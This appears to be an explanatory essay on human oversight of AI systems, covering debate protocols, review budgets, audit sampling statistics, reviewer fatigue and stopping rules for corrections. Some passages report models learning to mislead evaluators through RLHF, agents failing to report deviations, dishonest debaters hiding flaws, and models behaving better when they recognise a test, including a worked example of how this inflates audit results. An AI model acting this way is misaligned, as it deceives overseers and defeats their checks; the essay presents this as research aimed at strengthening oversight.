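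Suppose one system drafts a contract and writes out every step of the reasoning behind it. An opposing system can point to one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent wins if that step is wrong and loses if it is sound. A truthful opponent will find a flaw if there is one, so one judgment is enough whether the reasoning has 100 steps or 100,000.

The judge still has to read where the alleged mistake is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge must read. For a computation of *s* basic logical operations, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. That is about 33 bits for a billion operations, and doubling the number of operations adds one more bit. Unlike the 2023 version, this one assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

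The constant number of judgments depends on several assumptions:

- A person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, and the first system has written all of it out.
- Both systems can accurately predict how a person would judge any step.
- The system on the side of the truth is trying to win.
- The judge gets the disputed step right.

The 2023 paper partly relaxes the last assumption by letting judgments vary at random. The number of judgments the judge needs is then proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much the final answer can change when the judgments of individual steps shift slightly. *K* stays small in a robust argument, however many steps it has, but in a fragile one it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The number of judgments would then grow with the square of the number of steps.

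A constant number of samples can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol draws about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. That figure comes from constants that make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer. Random variation also doesn't account for a judge who is consistently wrong about a certain kind of question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open.

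### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. Debaters can do less by breaking a claim into smaller claims and arguing about only one of them, but this lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, using tests that don't require finding its factors. The dishonest debater still argues that it is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number.

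Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) present in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changes what the honest debater has to do:

1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each one is to be true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

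If neither debater can find the false range, the estimator can assign each range a small probability of being false. The prover then gains very little, because it can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong.

The method needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the smaller claims. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. The claim that most studies support it remains true unless a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong, so the argument has a stability parameter ρ of 4. In general, if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. The protocol rejects claims that have only unstable arguments, even when they are true. This protects the judge from false claims.

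A person makes a judgment only in the last round, but training may still need a large number of debates. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) when there are *d* levels of smaller claims. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest reward at stake in the final round. If the actual reward were that small, detecting it during training could take a very large number of debates. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

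### Checking without a debate

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that two debating AI systems may have unequal abilities and that both may be untruthful. They instead use a single system that must prove its answer to a person. Their method works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong. For such tasks, the version that needs the fewest checks requires the person to check on the order of 1/ε judgments. This version assumes that a dishonest system has limited computing power.

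A simplified example shows why this saves work. Suppose an AI system summarizes 100,000 complaints by predicting how a person would classify each one, and its conclusion would still hold with up to 1,000 wrong predictions. If more than 1,000 are wrong, a person who checks 300 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Checking 300 would also be enough for a million complaints if the conclusion could tolerate 10,000 mistakes. The full method also has to prove that the system asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

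No such method can work for every task. If a single wrong judgment could reverse the conclusion, the person might have to check every judgment. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy uses more human time for each judgment, so it is worthwhile only if the checks it saves outnumber the extra answers.

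### How much review real systems need

Measured review rates can differ widely even between systems that look equally good. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. One audit checked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers looked for the confidence cut-off that would send the fewest cases to a clinician while keeping the combined reliability of system and clinician at least 76%.

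| | Accuracy without review | Share of cases needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

In 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite being slightly more accurate. When two systems are about equally accurate, the one whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones needs less review. Both systems also need more review than the gap between their accuracy and the 76% target suggests. If clinicians never made a mistake, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its average reliability to 76%. The actual share is higher because a cut-off qualifies only if new cases support the target with statistical confidence, which requires a margin of safety.

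The researchers assumed a success rate for the clinicians instead of measuring it. When they varied this assumption, the share of cases needing review ranged from 27.2% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.6% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5. The clinicians' skill can therefore matter more than the choice between these two systems.

The need for review also varies between questions within one task. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reports on a system that extracts facts from police crash reports. The target was for 90% of the reports flagged for each fact to be correct. The system met this target without review for six of 16 facts, but people had to check 72.2% of the reports flagged for wrong-way driving. An overseer who applied one review rate to every fact would waste time on some and miss errors in others.

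The amount of review needed also depends on the standard used to judge the system's answers. Nine of the facts could be compared with both human judgments and the codes already in the crash database. With the existing codes as the standard, eight of the nine needed review of nearly every flagged report. All nine needed less review when human judgments were the standard. A budget based on unreliable records can therefore include a great deal of unnecessary review.

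### What developers check

Reviewers don't always read what the people setting a budget expect them to read. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits on the agent, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the finished work, but they rarely watched it run.

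Some read every line of important code. Others saved time in one of four ways:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library.

Each shortcut can miss a particular kind of error. For example, a good plan doesn't show what the agent did when later evidence contradicted the plan, and tests check only what their author thought of. The last shortcut reduces checking when the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

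Developers also had more to read after corrections, because an agent fixing one problem might change other parts of the code, and they felt they had to review everything again. If a full review takes 20 minutes and each version has a 50% chance of needing another fix, the developer will read two versions on average, so the budget should allow 40 minutes.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and twelve of the developers worked at the same company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this made it easier to leave the agent unwatched, so the same habits may be riskier with agents that work for many hours.

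### When more review makes results worse

Reviewers can also become less effective as their workload grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how this happens. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Reviewers may accept a suggestion because a machine made it, or because they saw it before forming their own view. Over time, they can also lose the skills to spot mistakes, because the system now does the work that kept them in practice.

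These effects can make a larger review budget counterproductive. Using the formula from Chatrath and colleagues, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

Suppose a company's reviewers check 30% of cases and get 95% of them right, while 80% of the cases accepted without review are right. Overall reliability is 84.5%. The company then doubles the share that the same people must review. The remaining unreviewed cases are easier, so 85% of them are right, but the overworked reviewers now get only 75% of theirs right. Reliability falls to 79%. The extra reviews would have raised reliability only if the reviewers had still gotten more than about 84% of their cases right.

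Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue and giving them regular practice in the underlying work. They also want software to slow people down at important decisions, so that they think before approving. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures would work together for people who supervise agents.

An organization can at least find out how far its reviewers' performance can decline before its plan fails. Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system still meets its target. The organization can compare that rate with its reviewers' success rate on cases with known answers, including some reviewed late in a shift. If its reviewers score lower, the organization needs more reviewers or an easier task for the system.

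## Deciding when enough corrections have been given

Corrections usually stop when nobody complains any more and reviewers no longer find mistakes. Both can happen while a system is still often wrong.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Users can complain only about errors they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model classify 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures and a clear sign in only 12%. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and others left without complaining.

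Part of this silence comes from conversations in which the user made one request and never wrote again. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Newer models failed much less often when given 2,000 of the same requests. Most of their failures still counted as invisible, although no user saw those answers.

Training on people's approval can make complaints even less informative. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When researchers rewarded correct answers instead, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. AI agents don't reliably report problems either. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, deviations were flagged only 31% of the time.

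Reviewers have a different problem, because they see only the cases someone selected. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test.

### What a clean random sample proves

If a share ε of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The largest error rate that a clean sample can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

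ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an overseer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.99%. For *n* clean outputs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that getting the bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean outputs, which would take about 100 hours to read at two minutes each. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean approvals leave room for an error rate of 25.9%.

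The 95% means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean outputs less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this system's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A sample with a few errors still gives a limit, but a higher one:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 reviews | Reviews needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
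| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |

The overseer has to choose the sample size before starting. Adding more reviews after a disappointing result, or stopping early after a good one, invalidates the calculation.

Repeated audits cause a similar problem. If five successive versions all have an error rate of 1%, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) describes a remedy: halving the allowed chance of a false pass with each audit. If the first audit allows 2.5%, the total chance of a false pass never exceeds 5%. With an error-rate limit of 1%, the first audit then needs 368 clean outputs, the second 437 and the third 505.

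Even a 1% limit on the error rate allows 200 errors a week in a system that produces 20,000 outputs a week, and those errors may fall mostly on one group. If 1% of expense claims are in foreign currencies, a random sample of 300 claims contains about three. Finding 299 such claims by random sampling would take about 30,000 reviews, so it is better to sample that group separately.

### Why suspicious-looking outputs don't count

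The calculation works only if every output had the same chance of selection. If reviewers find no errors in the 300 claims the system is least sure about, they still can't put an upper limit on how often it makes confident mistakes, such as those on claims with manager's notes. Reading more of the claims it is unsure about wouldn't help.

An overseer can estimate the error rate from both suspicious and random outputs if the calculation keeps the two groups separate. Suppose the overseer reads the 240 most suspicious outputs and 60 random ones from the other 19,760. Each random output represents about 329 outputs. If the first group contains 12 errors and the second contains one, the estimate is 12 + 329 = 341 errors, or 1.7% of all 20,000 outputs. If the 60 random outputs are all clean, the error rate among the less suspicious outputs could still be as high as 4.9%, and the other 240 reviews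 can't lower that limit.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to decide what to review. The method sends a person every output below a confidence threshold, spot-checks the others with a known probability γ, and adjusts the threshold as errors appear. The share of errors that escape review approaches a chosen target, however good or bad the confidence scores are.

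The guaranteed margin is at least 1/(γ × total number of errors), so it is loose when spot checks or errors are rare. If γ is 0.3% and the system makes 400 errors a week, the margin takes more than eight weeks to fall to ten percentage points.

The sample must also come from the outputs that people will use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) compares two models that help choose designs. They had almost the same error rate in an ordinary audit, 24.7% and 25.2%, but in use one never failed and the other always did. The audit had sampled designs in general, while people would use only the ones the model ranked highest. If an AI system drafts five replies and sends the best, the overseer should therefore audit the replies that are sent.

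### Tests with only a few questions

Random audits take so many reviews that a short test of the learner's objective would be very useful. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of driving test for robots. A robot passes if its behaviour is always among the best choices under the person's reward function.

The test's two main assumptions are that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot both know, and that the robot always does what scores best under its own weights. Each comparison between a good action and a worse one then gives a linear inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester needs to check only the few that don't.

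In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 points at a green goal square, loses 1 on each white square and loses 50 on each blue water square. Two questions are enough:

- Would the robot rather go to the goal than cross more white squares?
- Would it rather cross white squares than blue ones?

Under the assumptions, any robot that answers yes to both will behave correctly everywhere on the island.

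A short test can still take a lot of work to prepare. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues made a perfectly accurate test with only six questions, but they selected those questions from 100 comparisons by a simulated person. In a pilot study with real people's comparisons, the test was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can check approximate alignment across infinitely many environments, but each question is a specially built environment in which the robot reveals everything it would do.

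Language models don't meet these conditions. Nobody has a complete list of the features they respond to, and they don't consistently maximize one reward. They may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite test can't show which objective such a model has. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model that complied fully when a prompt clearly signalled a test, but not when the signal was only implicit. Failing a test is still informative, but passing shows only how the model behaves under test conditions.

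A system that recognizes when it is being tested can distort a larger audit too. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 2%, recognizes 80% of test cases and makes 90% fewer errors on those. Its error rate in the audit is then 0.56%, and its chance of producing 300 outputs without an error rises from 0.2% to 19%. deVadoss proposes secretly sampling live outputs and judging them afterwards, so that the system can't tell which outputs will be audited.

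### Letting the learner decide

A robot can sometimes estimate whether it has seen enough demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) describes a robot that tracks which reward functions could explain a person's demonstrations. It stops asking for more when it is 95% confident that its behaviour is close enough to the best possible under the person's reward function.

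A study of 11 people compared this rule with two simpler ones. In a grid task, the robot needed demonstrations for 22% of the squares with this rule, 45% with a rule that stopped when three demonstrations in a row had changed nothing, and 64% with a rule that checked the robot against demonstrations set aside for testing. People's ratings of the results didn't differ significantly between the rules.

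In simulations, the "nothing has changed" rule was much worse at recognizing when the robot had learned enough. Several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information. Likewise, an overseer whose last few corrections made no difference may have been correcting the same kind of error each time. The better rule again assumes that the robot and the person use the same features, so it can't replace an audit of a language model.

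### What missed errors do to the limit

The audit calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only a share *s* of errors, the limit has to be divided by *s*. Veterinary researchers make the same kind of adjustment when they use an imperfect test to show that a herd is free of disease.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Upper limit after 300 apparently clean outputs | Apparently clean outputs needed for a limit of 1% |
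|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 748 |

If reviewers never notice a certain kind of error, no sample is large enough to rule it out.

Reviewers often miss errors, even when they are experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They also often left their own ratings unchanged after seeing a planted error, so noticing a problem didn't always lead to a correction.

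### Confident reviewers who missed defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They decided for themselves when to stop, moving on once the code had passed and they were satisfied with it.

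They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

Most of them did check the code. The difficulty was in finding the right check:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
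| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't.

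*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar pattern. The 86 programmers in the study correctly judged 74% of true statements about code but only 49% of false ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases.

An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to stop. Time spent is a better sign. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time needed for the repair. Feedback may help. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

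People may also be least alert when they are thinking of stopping. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake. The share of defects participants fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. An organization therefore has to measure its own catch rate rather than rely on this study's.

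### Measuring what reviewers catch

The usual way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. Someone puts errors into copies of correct outputs, then mixes the copies into the review queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

Planted errors need to resemble real ones, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. An organization that plants only wrong figures in expense claims could therefore overestimate how often reviewers notice a missing receipt.

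Reviewers also flag some outputs that are correct. If they flag a share *p* of real outputs, a share *s* of planted errors and a share *f* of outputs known to be correct, the estimated error rate is

(*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

For example, if reviewers flag 6% of real outputs, 60% of planted errors and 2% of correct outputs, the estimated error rate is 6.9%. The formula works only if reviewers are as good at spotting real errors as planted ones. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) uses the same formula to adjust for mistakes by AI judges.

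### A stopping procedure

1. **Set the limit.** Choose the highest acceptable error rate, with separate limits for groups where errors do more harm. Stop changing the system until the audit is over.
2. **Choose the outputs.** Pick them at random from those in real use, without giving the system any sign of which ones.
3. **Plant errors.** Add about 50 altered copies of various kinds, and make sure they can't reach a customer or become training data.
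4. **Review them.** Have a second person check every output that the first reviewer flags, so that false alarms don't count as errors.
5. **Calculate the limit.** Use a cautious estimate of the catch rate, because 50 planted errors measure it only roughly.
6. **Stop or continue.** If the result is too high, return to correcting. Audit the next version with new outputs and half the allowed chance of a false pass.

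Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is probably near 80%, but it could be as low as 66%. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error each for the catch rate and the audit, and reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, the upper limit on the system's error rate is about 1.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 555 outputs with no errors found. Reading those outputs and the planted errors takes roughly 20 hours, or two weeks of the overseer's time.

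The result applies only to the version and the mix of work that the overseer audited. deVadoss therefore treats it as a claim that lapses when the system changes, when an alarm goes off or when a set period ends. An overseer should start checking again if any of these happens:

- The developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.
- The rules of the task change, or new kinds of case become common.
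- A small weekly sample turns up too many errors.
- The agreed period since the last audit runs out.

After a small change, the overseer can start with the tests on near and far cases, but still needs a new audit to make the same claim about the error rate.

For the weekly sample, an overseer might read 30 random outputs and resume corrections after finding three errors within four weeks. If the overseer catches every error, this rule has a 94% chance of detecting an error rate of 5% within four weeks, but only a 43% chance of detecting a rate of 2%. If the error rate is 0.5%, the rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. A larger sample would detect small increases sooner.

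An overseer can resume corrections while the system keeps doing the work. deVadoss shows that handing the work back to people is worthwhile only if the errors this prevents cost more than the people's time. Suppose the system now gets 5% of claims wrong, people get 2% wrong, and each error costs £100. Handing the claims back reduces the cost of errors by an average of £3 per claim. If a person's time costs £4 per claim, it is cheaper to leave the system running while the overseer corrects it, as long as none of its errors could do serious harm.
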